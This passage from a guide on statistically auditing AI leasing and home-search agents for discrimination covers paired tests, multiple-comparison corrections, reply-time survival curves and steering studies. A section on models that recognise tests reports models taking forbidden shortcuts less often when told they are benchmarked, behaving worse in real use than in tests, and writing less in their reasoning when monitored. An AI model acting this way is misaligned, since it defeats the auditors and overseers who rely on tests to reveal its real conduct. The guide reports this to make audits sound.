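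Missing answers can distort the comparison too. In Lo's largest run, 4.7% of answers to requests without a cue were unusable, against 2.4% of those to requests with a typically Black name, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Lo therefore recalculated each gap twice, filling in the missing answers first with the values that would raise it most and then with those that would lower it most. Both extremes were compatible with no gap. When the tester writes to a live leasing agent, a missing answer is itself a result, because the applicant didn't get a reply.

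### Measuring replicate noise

Replicate noise arises because most products run their models with some randomness. Setting the randomness to zero would make the answers steadier, but they would no longer represent what users get, so it is better to repeat each message. Samad and colleagues ran each combination of identity, city and wording 20 times, and Lo ran each one three times.

Lo's figures illustrate how large the noise can be. One of the outcomes was how far the rent of the recommended flats exceeded that of the best available ones. When Lo repeated an identical request to the cheapest of the three models, this figure had a standard deviation of about $190 a month. A single pair of requests could easily differ by $200 or $300 with no discrimination at all. Averaging shrinks the noise:

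noise in the average gap = σ × √(2 / (n × r))

where σ is the standard deviation between identical runs, n the number of renters and r the number of runs for each identity. With a σ of $190, 150 renters and three runs, the noise in the average gap is about $13. The formula leaves out real variation between renters, which more runs can't reduce. If the agent treats families worse only when they have a low budget, running one wealthy family's request a thousand times won't reveal it. New renters are usually worth more than extra runs for the same renter. It would also be a mistake to treat 6,840 calls as 6,840 independent observations when they concern only 150 renters.

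Lo used a permutation test to check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. A program shuffles the identity labels among each renter's answers, recalculates the average gap, and does this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one, so a p-value of 0.03 means that 3% of shuffles did. Yes-or-no outcomes have their own tests, such as McNemar's, and so do reply times.

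Lo also set a stricter rule in advance, to disregard any identity effect smaller than the replicate noise, whatever its p-value. Lo therefore set aside a statistically significant difference of $27.60 a month in favour of voucher holders. The rule protects against exaggerating a fluke, but it is too strict for a discrimination audit because it compares the effect with the noise in individual answers. The evidence comes from an average over many answers, in which most of that noise cancels out. An agent could quote every family $50 a month more than it otherwise would and still pass if its quotes also varied by $190. The auditor should use replicate noise to work out how many runs are needed, and decide separately how small a gap is too small to matter.

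### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit usually compares several groups on several outcomes. An auditor who counts every p-value below 0.05 as a finding has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent comparisons, even if the system treats everyone alike. Lo made 48 comparisons between identities, so two or three would probably have looked significant by chance.

The usual remedy is a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, here to 5%. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a threshold, which is its rank divided by the number of comparisons, times 0.05. The auditor then finds the highest-ranked p-value that is within its threshold and reports that result along with every smaller one. Suppose an audit of families with children gives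 these five p-values:

| Outcome | p-value | Rank | Threshold | Within threshold? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats offered | 0.004 | 1 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| Deposit | 0.022 | 2 | 0.02 | no | yes |
| Documents requested | 0.028 | 3 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| Rent quoted | 0.045 | 4 | 0.04 | no | no |
| Tour dates offered | 0.300 | 5 | 0.05 | no | no |

The third result is the last one within its threshold, so the auditor reports the first three. The deposit counts even though it narrowly missed its own threshold, because a weaker result passed. Without the correction, the rent gap would also have been a finding. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons and uses that as the threshold for every one. Here the threshold is 0.01, and only the number of flats meets it. This method suits an auditor who must avoid even one false accusation, but it misses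 more real gaps than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

Either correction works only if the auditor counts every comparison. An auditor who tests 40 outcomes and publishes the best five has to correct for all 40. Auditors can group comparisons into families and correct within each, as Lo did, but they need to define the families before collecting the data. The 1995 procedure assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, which is often reasonable for related outcomes such as rent and deposit.

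### When the audit finds no difference

A p-value above 0.05 means only that the audit failed to detect a gap. The agent may treat everyone alike, or the audit may have been too small. A landlord who commissions only ten pairs of messages could get a reassuring result even if the agent discriminates.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say $50 a month, and then asks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. In practice, this means calculating a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checking that all of it lies between −$50 and +$50. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, one for each limit, with a 5% risk of error in each.)

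Lo used this method to test whether a more precise instruction to minimise rent changed a model's recommendations. With all 150 renters, the precise wording made a difference of $3, with an interval from −$11 to +$18, which is good evidence that it made no material difference. With a subset of 55 renters, the difference was $24, with an interval from −$6 to +$54. Neither result was statistically significant, so an auditor who looked only at significance would have described both as "no difference", even though the subset result didn't rule out a difference of more than $50.

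Lo relied on significance tests for the identity cues and warned that these could rule out only gaps above about $350 a month. That seems too cautious, because the $350 looks like the spread among individual renters, and the average gap is estimated much more precisely. For example, Lo reports that mentioning a voucher changed the first model's rent gap by −$17.48 (p = 0.247), which implies a 90% interval of roughly −$42 to +$7. This result would have passed a $50 equivalence test if Lo had specified one for this comparison beforehand.

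Choosing the limit requires a judgement about harm, which can't be made from statistics. Fifty dollars a month is $600 a year, which many tenants would notice. An auditor who works for the landlord has a reason to choose a loose limit, so auditors should publish the limit before they collect any data.

### Models that recognise a test

Human landlords sometimes suspect that an enquirer is a tester, and so do AI models, perhaps more often. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, published its concerns in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on that publication, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators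 were reading it. A model that considers the possibility may still be unsure, and a routine question about a flat may arouse less suspicion than a test designed to provoke misbehaviour.

It is less clear how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post on a small experiment, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs of one task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If discrimination responded in the same way as Fable 5.2's shortcuts, an obvious test would make the agent look fairer than it is.

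Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and a correct description moved its score in the opposite direction from a wrong one. In a discrimination audit, revealing the subject of the test may therefore be a greater danger than revealing that it is a test. "I am a Black man looking for a two-bedroom flat" comes close to revealing the subject, whereas a question about the nearest primary school tells the agent about the user's children with little hint of an audit.

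An agent's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a paired test most when one message raises more suspicion than the other. If only the message with the cue looks like a test, the agent may treat that applicant with special care, and the auditor will record good behaviour that real applicants never see. If both messages look equally suspicious, the comparison still appears fair, but the results may show only how the agent behaves when it suspects a test.

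Realistic test traffic reduces both risks. AISI built a tool for this purpose that imitates real working conditions, as its *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains. Test environments also need believable data and tool responses, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), because inconsistencies can reveal that they are tests. A fixed list of 120 flats pasted into a prompt is easy to control, but few renters would send one. A live leasing agent already has its usual instructions, listings and tools, so the tester only needs to make the messages convincing.

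Auditors can base those messages on real enquiries, including their typing errors and irrelevant questions, and vary the wording between pairs but not within them. They can send the messages from separate accounts, spaced out over ordinary hours. A developer or landlord with access to past conversations can also remove the personal details from real ones and replay them with only the cue changed. Before the audit starts, auditors should mix some test messages with real ones and ask a person or another model to pick out the tests. If the person or model can do this reliably, the agent probably can too.

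Reading the model's written reasoning is useful but not sufficient. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less once they knew a monitor was watching. An auditor with access to the programming interface can directly test the effect of expecting an audit by running some pairs twice, once unchanged and once with an added line announcing a fairness test. If the gap between identities shrinks when the line is present, the agent's treatment of applicants depends on whether it expects an audit, and results from unrealistic tests of that agent deserve little trust.

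## Testing for unequal screening, terms and response times

Human landlords often disadvantage applicants without rejecting them, and an AI agent that handles enquiries for a landlord can do the same. In 2025, fair housing groups in Los Angeles ran paired tests comparing how landlords treated applicants with and without housing vouchers. In 55% of cases, according to LAist, landlords discriminated more subtly than by refusing, giving voucher holders worse lease terms or steering them towards less desirable flats. An auditor who recorded only acceptances and rejections would have missed these cases. An audit of a provider-side agent therefore needs to measure several outcomes, from the first message to the final terms.

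### What to record

| Outcome | What the auditor records | How to compare the two testers |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Whether the agent answers the enquiry within a fixed period, such as a week | McNemar's test |
| Viewing | Whether the agent offers a specific time | McNemar's test |
| Extra documents | Each document the agent asks for, and when | McNemar's test |
| Rent, deposit and fees | The first figure quoted and the last | Average difference within pairs |
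| Time to first reply | Minutes until the first message that answers the question | Sign test and survival curves |
| Time to a firm offer | Hours until an offer that the applicant could accept | Sign test and survival curves |

Each outcome needs a written definition before the audit starts. An automatic "thanks for your interest" shouldn't count as a reply, or every applicant will appear to have received one within seconds. Refusals can also be hard to classify, because software rarely states them directly. *TourMart* (2026), an audit of whether AI travel agents favour products that pay them commission, searches the answers for set phrases such as "unable to find" and "no suitable". A leasing audit could do the same and have a person check a sample.

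The auditor should record how applicants get a viewing as well as whether they get one. Fair housing groups tested Tenant Turner, a platform that lets renters book their own tours, and found that landlords could use its settings to limit self-booking by voucher holders. Tenant Turner replied that these renters could still contact the landlord directly, so a test that checked only whether a voucher holder could eventually see the flat might have found nothing wrong. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026) reports that the company has since removed the settings and paid the groups $85,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

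Demands for extra documents are easy to overlook because each one sounds reasonable. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) measures them in AI systems that assess job applicants, borrowers and patients. The model may request one more piece of information before it decides, and the study compares how often it does so when only the applicant's name changes. The model never receives the information, so the method can't measure how long the request would delay the applicant. A tester dealing with a live leasing agent can supply the document and see what happens next.

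Voucher holders have to provide some paperwork from the housing agency. The auditor should list this paperwork in advance and count only demands beyond it, much as Lo separated useful adaptation to a voucher from worse recommendations.

A firm offer is the hardest outcome to observe, because landlords usually want a credit check first and an invented person has no credit history. An outside group will probably have to stop at the application form, as HUD's national studies did. A landlord or software vendor can go further by putting invented applicants through a test copy of the system. Testers who get a viewing should cancel it promptly so they don't take the slot from someone who needs a home.

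### Comparing yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose an auditor sends 400 pairs of enquiries about two-bedroom flats to a leasing agent. Tester A has no children and tester B has two. In 332 pairs, the agent invites both testers to a viewing or neither. It invites only tester A in 46 pairs and only tester B in 22, so the net gap is 24 pairs out of 400, or 6 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily have produced this gap. If the agent took no account of children, each of the 68 unequal pairs would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either tester, and about 34 would go each way. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

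McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (46 − 22)² / (46 + 22) = 24² / 68 = 8.5

Here b is the number of pairs in which the agent invited only tester A, and c is the number in which it invited only tester B. With no discrimination, a statistic at least this large would occur about four times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.004). The formula omits the 332 equal pairs because they favour neither tester, but those pairs do affect the estimated size of the gap, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points.

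With a couple of dozen unequal pairs or fewer, the auditor should use the exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. In this example, it gives p ≈ 0.005. *TourMart* uses the exact version as its main test.

The auditor also has to decide how many pairs to send. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that if the gap is real, four out of five such audits would detect it at the 5% level. The number of pairs required is

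n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d²

where d is the net gap and D is the share of pairs in which the agent treats the testers differently. In the example, d is 0.06 and D is 68/400, or 0.17, so n is about 370. The 400 pairs were just enough.

Detecting a gap of 3 points instead of 6 would take roughly four times as many pairs, about 1,480. Replicate noise also raises the number needed, because it makes some pairs unequal for reasons unrelated to children. If D doubled to 0.34 and the gap stayed at 6 points, the auditor would need about 740 pairs. Larger gaps take far fewer pairs to detect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that in a Toronto study by Akaabre, Hackworth and Keckesova (2025), Black applicants got positive replies from landlords nearly 12 percentage points less often than white applicants. With D at 0.17, about 90 pairs would be enough to detect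 a gap of 12 points.

Few buildings could receive 370 pairs of enquiries without somebody noticing. The number is more realistic when one vendor supplies the same leasing agent to hundreds of buildings, but McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten pairs sent to the same building share one landlord's instructions, so they provide less information about the vendor's product than ten pairs sent to ten buildings. The auditor can send only a few pairs to each building, or use a permutation test that keeps all the pairs from a building together.

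When an audit covers more than two groups, the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups should be compared with the spread of as many identical runs as there are groups. For six groups, that means six identical runs. The difference between two identical runs is too small a baseline, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are. Morla and colleagues used that baseline in an early draft, where the gap between their six groups was about 2.4 times the noise, and they read this as a substantial disparity. They later proved that even a system with no bias would show a ratio of about 2.25.

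### Comparing prices and terms

For rents, deposits and prices, the auditor subtracts one tester's quote from the other's in each pair and averages the differences. Both testers must ask about the same flat and lease length. Prices are harder to compare when the products differ, as in an experiment in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), where AI merchants chose a separate product bundle and price for each customer based on past purchases. The paper notes that the customers paid different prices because they received different products. An auditor who let a seller's agent choose the bundle couldn't separate differences in price from differences in product.

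Auditors should record the first quote separately, even when the parties go on to negotiate. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had leading language models bargain with each other and found that the initial offer strongly predicted the final agreement. If a leasing agent quotes some renters a higher starting price, those renters will probably pay more, even if the agent concedes the same amount to everyone.

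A price comparison can also mislead if some testers never get a quote. An agent might ignore most enquiries from families but quote the normal rent to the few it answers, so its quotes would look fair. The auditor should therefore compare prices only within pairs in which both testers got a quote, and report next to that result how often only one tester in a pair got one.

The best-known evidence that language models suggest different prices depending on a person's name is now mainly of historical interest. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and five other models of that period for advice about a named person. In some prompts, the user wanted to buy a bicycle, car or house from that person and asked how much to offer first. Other prompts asked what salary to offer a new employee, or who would win an election or a chess match. The researchers ran each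 of 42 prompts 100 times with each of 40 names, which gave 168,000 answers.

GPT-4 suggested much lower opening offers for a bicycle or car when the seller had a typically Black name, and lower offers to women than to men for all three purchases tested. Black women's names got the worst results across the whole study. Lower offers would benefit the buyer who asked for the advice at the seller's expense, so a seeker-side agent can discriminate against the other party while serving its own user well.

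The gap in suggested offers depended on what else the prompt included. When it gave a market value, such as $15,000 for a 2015 Honda Accord, the offers became almost identical for every name. Descriptive details without a figure were less reliable at closing the gap and sometimes made it worse. For the house, adding details created a racial gap where there had been none, and some of GPT-4's answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

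An advertised rent gives a leasing agent the same sort of anchor, so gaps may be more likely in terms without a published figure, such as the deposit, a waived fee, a free month, or the price of a used sofa. An auditor with a limited budget should make sure to ask about these.

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) tested five openly available models from 2024 on loan terms. The prompt described a Black or white man walking into a bank and gave his credit score. The paper illustrates its results with the smallest model, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, which quoted higher interest rates to Black applicants than to white ones when scores were below 600. The gap shrank once scores passed 650. Cook and Kazinnik also report that, at the low end, the model's confidence in approval was higher for Black applicants than for white ones. An audit that recorded only approvals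 would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one that recorded only interest rates, and an audit of applicants with excellent credit would have found little difference in either.

### How an agent can cause a delay

Even an agent that answers within seconds can leave an applicant waiting, because it usually works alongside other software and human staff.

Ranking leads is one cause of unequal response times. If software scores enquiries by how likely they are to produce a signed lease, and staff work down the list, applicants with low scores wait longest and may get no reply on a busy day. The score may depend on a postcode or on how the applicant intends to pay, which can correlate with race.

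Verification adds time after the first reply. If the office asks for another payslip, the applicant may take a day to send it and the office another day to check it. This delay shows up in the time to a firm offer, not in the time to the first reply. Counting how many messages each tester has to send before getting an offer helps to locate the delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) takes a similar approach in an experiment on AI systems that negotiate supply contracts, recording how many rounds each deal takes and how much of its value remains after a deduction for delay.

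The agent may also refer the applicant to a human. Many leasing chatbots combine generative AI with scripted compliance rules, according to Spencer Fane, and a script may hand over any question on a legally sensitive subject. Such a rule may be meant to keep the landlord out of legal trouble, but it can delay the answer. Jinbo Chen, the founder of a leasing-technology company, describes a hypothetical case in the trade publication Multifamily Dive. On a Saturday, one renter asks a chatbot about a balcony and immediately gets photos, prices and an application link. Ten minutes later, another asks whether the same flat is wheelchair accessible and is told that someone will be in touch on Monday, by which time the flat has gone.

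Chen's example would not work as a paired test, because the two renters asked different questions. The chatbot might refer any unusual question to a human, including one about whether a grand piano fits in the lift. In a better test, the renters ask two different questions that the chatbot is equally unlikely to have stored answers to, and only one of the questions concerns a disability. The auditor can also have both renters ask about the balcony, and have one add that they use a wheelchair. If that renter waits longer for the same information, the difficulty of the question can't explain the delay.

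Every tester should answer the agent's messages after the same fixed interval, say ten minutes, so that the testers' own delays don't distort the comparison. The timestamps in the saved exchange then show whether a wait came from the agent, the office or a request for documents.

An audit's findings can depend heavily on which delay it measures, as a study of ride-hailing shows. In *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies*, Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2021) sent passengers on nearly 1,000 Uber and Lyft trips around Boston, using accounts with typically white or typically Black names, chosen at random. Uber drivers saw the name only after accepting a trip, and they were twice as likely to cancel on passengers with typically Black names. Lyft drivers saw the name before accepting, and the researchers found no difference in their cancellations.

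Lyft drivers may still have discriminated, because a driver who sees a passenger's name before accepting can decline the ride, and a count of cancellations would miss this. On Uber, the extra cancellations did not lead to measurably longer waits, presumably because another driver was usually close by. Delays are more likely to harm renters, because a flat may go to someone else in the meantime and is harder to replace than a car ride.

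Racial bias persisted after later changes to the apps. A second experiment by Jorge Mejia and Chris Parker, in Washington, D.C., in late 2018, varied riders' names and profile pictures. *New research finds racial bias in rideshare platforms* (2020) reports that the experiment still found racial bias, and also found bias against riders who showed support for LGBT people.

### Comparing reply times

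Average reply times can be badly misleading because they leave out applicants who never get a reply. Suppose an agent answers 90 of 100 childless applicants within five minutes and the other ten after three days. It also answers 90 of 100 parents within five minutes, but never answers the other ten. The average wait is more than seven hours for the childless applicants and five minutes or less for the parents, even though the parents got worse service.

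Statisticians call an unanswered message "censored". If the audit stops after a week, the auditor knows only that any reply would have taken longer than a week. Deleting the message discards that information, and recording its reply time as exactly seven days counts a reply that the auditor never saw.

A survival curve uses what the auditor does know. It shows the share of applicants still waiting after each length of time. The standard method, named after Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, multiplies together the share who remain unanswered at each step:

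share still waiting at time t = product of (1 − replies at each step / applicants waiting just before it)

Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 enquiries in the first hour, leaving 40% waiting. A technical fault then closes the mailboxes of ten of the 40 unanswered testers, so the auditor can follow only 30. The agent answers 15 of these by the end of the next day. Half of the 30 are still waiting, so the estimated share of the whole group still waiting is 40% × 50% = 20%. Leaving out the ten lost testers would give 17%, and assuming that none of them got a reply would give 25%.

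The method assumes that the lost cases would have waited about as long as the rest. That is reasonable when a mailbox breaks but not when someone else rents the flat. If the auditor stopped following enquiries whenever the flat was let, the results would leave out the worst cases of an agent that stalled families until the flats had gone. Those applicants never got a useful reply, so the auditor should count them as "still waiting" until the end of the audit.

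Plotting a response-time curve for each group of testers shows when the groups' results diverge. If the curves separate in the first minute, that suggests the software handles the groups differently from the start. If they match overnight and separate at nine in the morning, the cause is more likely to be the order in which staff work through referrals.

To test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, the auditor can use a sign test, which needs only to know which tester in each pair waited less. Suppose that in 200 pairs, tester A got the quicker answer in 118 and tester B in 74, with 8 ties. The ties drop out, and

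z = (118 − 74) / √(118 + 74) = 44 / 13.9 = 3.2

If the agent treated the testers alike, fewer than two in a thousand audits would produce a z of 3.2 or more in either direction. Squaring z gives McNemar's test statistic. The log-rank test, the usual test for comparing survival curves, gives the same answer if the auditor applies it pair by pair.

Unanswered messages are easy to handle when comparing response times. If only one tester gets a reply, that tester had the shorter wait. If neither does, the pair is a tie. Because one tester has to write first, the auditor should compare how long each waited after writing, not who heard back first.

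The sign test does not measure how much longer anyone waited. A leasing agent that consistently answered parents two seconds later would fail it, although no parent would be worse off. The auditor can avoid this by setting a margin in advance, such as treating any difference under ten minutes as a tie, and by reporting the typical difference in hours alongside the test. The margin should be shorter where flats are rented quickly.

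### Experiments with AI systems that screen, negotiate or shop

Few published experiments still have an AI agent screen tenants, negotiate or shop while researchers vary the other party's identity. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closest to tenant screening. Chupilkin asked 18 models from 12 developers to rate a rental application from 0 to 100. The applicant wanted a one-bedroom flat at $1,500 a month, earned $60,000 a year, and had good references and no missed rent. Chupilkin stated the applicant's race, sex, age group, education and type of citizenship in the prompt, and ran all 32 combinations ten times per model.

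The models rated Black applicants 1.6 points higher than white applicants on average (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.0), and the difference was in the same direction for all 18 models. Women scored 0.7 points higher than men, and people with degrees scored 1.2 points higher than people without. Age and citizenship made almost no difference. White men without degrees had the lowest average score, 86.6, and Black women with degrees averaged 3.6 points more.

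These differences between good ratings are small, and their effect depends on how a landlord uses the scores. They would change very little if everyone above 70 gets a viewing, but two points could decide who comes first if an agent ranks 20 applicants for one flat. Chupilkin also tested only one, fairly strong, financial profile, so the results may not hold for people whose income barely covers the rent. The explicit labels may also have prompted the models to compensate in a way that names would not.

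The experiments that used names were about hiring, but most of the recent ones had similar results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave paired résumés to 14 models and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. Only the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured typically white names, by 2.1 percentage points. Models that favoured typically Black names also tended to favour women's names. Morla and colleagues likewise found that white men's names got the lowest scores wherever they detected a consistent effect, which was only in hiring, not in lending or medical triage. The effect was at most about a third as large as the variation between identical runs, and three of their four models came from one company.

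*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested how seven models chose between doctors with randomly assigned names. The models relied mostly on ratings and price, and they favoured doctors near the top of the list. They also slightly favoured names that suggested a woman or a member of a minority, but never mentioned this when explaining their choices. A landlord who asks an AI leasing agent to justify its shortlist may therefore get an explanation that sounds sincere but omits the influence of applicants' names.

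Salinas and colleagues found the opposite of these results in systems only two or three years older, and Tonneau and colleagues showed that the direction of the gap can change with the identity cue. These results therefore do not establish that leasing agents now favour Black applicants. Because the direction can vary, and because fair housing law protects white applicants from racial discrimination too, an audit should use two-sided tests, which can detect a gap in either direction.

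Other experiments vary the identity of the person the agent represents. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views who faced everyday choices. In 20 scenarios with a formal and an informal way of getting in touch, such as reserving a childcare place through an online portal or by text message, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced a gap, so the figures don't measure how common such gaps are. Playing a character is also different from carrying out a user's instructions.

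Still, the result is another reason to test a landlord's agent with scripted enquiries. If a renter's own agent sends a casual text for one user and completes the official form for another, the second user may get a faster reply for reasons unrelated to the landlord's software.

Neither bargaining study varied the race, sex or family status of the other party. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that more capable models captured more of the value of a deal and accepted fewer bad contracts. If one tester's agent runs on a more capable model than the other's, that difference alone could produce a gap in the final price, so both testers need the same product, subscription and settings.

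A more basic limitation is that none of the screening experiments tested a live leasing agent. Chupilkin's models read one short prompt and returned a number. Morla and colleagues call their systems agents, but each decision was a single call to a model without tools. They cite Karvonen and Marks, who found that telling a model to avoid bias reduced hiring gaps in bare prompts but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic detail. A leasing agent works with a lot of that detail, including the building's policies and everything the applicant has written so far, so these short tests may be a poor guide to how it treats people.

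## Testing for steering in housing search

A personal agent that searches for a home can steer its user through its choice of areas, even though it never turns the user away. To test for this, the auditor makes the same request for users of different races and compares the areas the agent recommends. A list of mostly Black districts isn't evidence of steering by itself, because the agent might give everyone that list. Audits that asked language models to name areas have found steering. In the most recent audit, the models chose from a fixed list of flats instead, and the user's identity made almost no difference to their choices.

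### Asking a model where to live

The first large audit, *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The audit used 168,000 prompts about renting or buying in the ten largest US cities where most residents belong to racial or ethnic minorities. The prompts varied the user's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) later adapted the task for other models. In one of its prompts, a white person moving to the Chicago area asks which neighbourhood to rent in.

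GPT-4 tended to send Black and white users to neighbourhoods where their own race was the majority, especially in more segregated cities. When the prompt didn't state a race, the answers most resembled those for white users, a pattern Liu and colleagues call "default whiteness". GPT-4 also sent minority users, and often voucher holders, to areas that scored lower on an index of economic opportunity.

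The audit covered only GPT-4 and tested only which areas it recommended. The results don't show which homes were available, so they can't show whether a user missed a cheaper or better-placed flat.

### Scoring the recommended areas

In June 2026, Samad and colleagues extended the method to seven models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 2, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. The developers have since replaced all seven. The researchers told each model that it was an estate agent advising a homebuyer from out of state, and asked it for five ZIP codes (US postcodes). They described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or did not mention race.

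The prompts had three levels of context. The simplest gave only the buyer's race. The next added one of four sets of preferences, such as a quiet area with good schools for a family with two small children, or a lively one near nightlife and public transport. The most detailed also included an instruction for the model to infer the buyer's priorities and use them. Samad and colleagues ran every combination 20 times in Chicago, Houston, New York and Los Angeles, which gave 20,160 answers.

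They then calculated each ZIP code's probability of recommendation, its share of all the recommendations a model made to buyers of one race in one city. With only race in the prompt, 20 answers gave 100 recommendations, so a ZIP code that appeared 15 times had a probability of 15%.

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) shows whether a model favoured ZIP codes where more residents shared the buyer's race. The calculation ranks the ZIP codes by their share of, say, Black residents, ranks them again by probability of recommendation, and compares the rankings:

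ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of ZIP codes and d is the difference between a ZIP code's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a model recommends five ZIP codes to Black buyers:

| ZIP code | Black residents | Probability of recommendation | Ranks | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 25% | 1 and 2 | 1 |
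| B | 55% | 30% | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| C | 30% | 20% | 3 and 3 | 0 |
| D | 12% | 15% | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| E | 4% | 10% | 5 and 5 | 0 |

The sum of d² is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and the model clearly favours areas with more Black residents. A high ρ is a reason to suspect steering but doesn't prove it. If the model made the same recommendations to white buyers, their correlation would also be 0.9 and there would be no steering. Samad and colleagues calculated each correlation separately and did not test the difference between buyers of different races.

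These are the statistically significant correlations for Chicago and Houston. A positive figure means that the model favoured areas with more residents of the buyer's own group:

| Buyer | Race only | With preferences | With inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, Black | Grok 0.52 | Claude 0.55, GPT-4o 0.46 | Gemini 0.47, Claude 0.45 |
| Chicago, Hispanic | GPT-4o 0.53 | Gemini 0.48 | none |
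| Chicago, white | GPT-4o 0.74, Grok 0.68 | Llama 0.39, Mistral −0.62 | Llama 0.49, Claude 0.48 |
| Houston, Black | Claude 0.55 | Llama −0.24, Grok −0.41 | none |
| Houston, Hispanic | Llama −0.48 | Llama −0.64, DeepSeek −0.47, Grok −0.39 | Grok −0.41, Llama −0.39, GPT-4o −0.31 |
| Houston, white | GPT-4o 0.56 | Mistral 0.61, Claude 0.60, Llama 0.58, Grok 0.54 | Claude 0.68, Llama 0.58, GPT-4o 0.37 |

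In Chicago, every significant result for Black and Hispanic buyers showed steering towards areas where their own group was larger, while in Houston nearly all showed steering away from such areas. Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification may have changed what the models associate with Houston's neighbourhoods, but they did not test this.

Houston also shows the problem with separate correlations. When the models inferred the buyer's priorities, they favoured ZIP codes with more white residents for Black and Hispanic buyers as well as for white buyers. The high figures for white buyers in Houston may therefore partly reflect a tendency to recommend whiter areas to everyone.

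Across all four cities, 63 of 252 possible correlations were significant. Chance alone would produce about 13, so the overall pattern is real, but individual correlations are less reliable. The highest, 0.90 for Mistral Large and Black buyers in Los Angeles, has a p-value that implies the calculation covered only about eight ZIP codes, apparently because it left out those the model never recommended. If a model sent Black buyers only to a few ZIP codes that were all about 90% Black, the racial makeup of those ZIP codes would barely vary, and the correlation could miss the steering completely.

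The clearest evidence comes from directly comparing buyers who make the same request. To estimate how much a recommendation might harm the buyer, Samad and colleagues used an opportunity index built from seven census measures: income, rent, home ownership, unemployment, poverty, public assistance and single motherhood. They converted each measure to a z-score (the number of standard deviations above or below the average), reversed the sign of those that suggest disadvantage, such as poverty, and added up the scores. Chicago's ZIP codes ranged from −11.6 to 8.55.

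For the family that wanted good schools and a quiet area, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent Black buyers to majority-Black ZIP codes on Chicago's South Side, many of which had low scores. They sent white buyers, Hispanic buyers and buyers of unstated race mainly to the North Side, where scores were generally positive. Requests that focused on budget and commute produced little steering outside Houston. A budget or a travel time leaves less to interpretation than the family's request for a "strong sense of safety and community".

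The index is only a rough measure of harm because it counts high rent as an advantage. An agent that found its user an equally pleasant but cheaper area could appear to have harmed them.

### Choosing from a fixed list of flats

In Lo's September 2026 audit, models chose five flats from a fixed list of 120 in New York instead of choosing an area. The audit also tested newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

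With a fixed list, the auditor can check whether the model passed over a better flat. Lo's main measure for this is strict dominance. One flat strictly dominates another if it is at least as good on rent, commute and number of bedrooms, and better on at least one of them. Suppose a renter wants one bedroom for up to $2,800 a month, within 45 minutes of work, and the list contains three suitable flats:

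| Flat | Rent | Commute | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,700 | 40 minutes | 1 |
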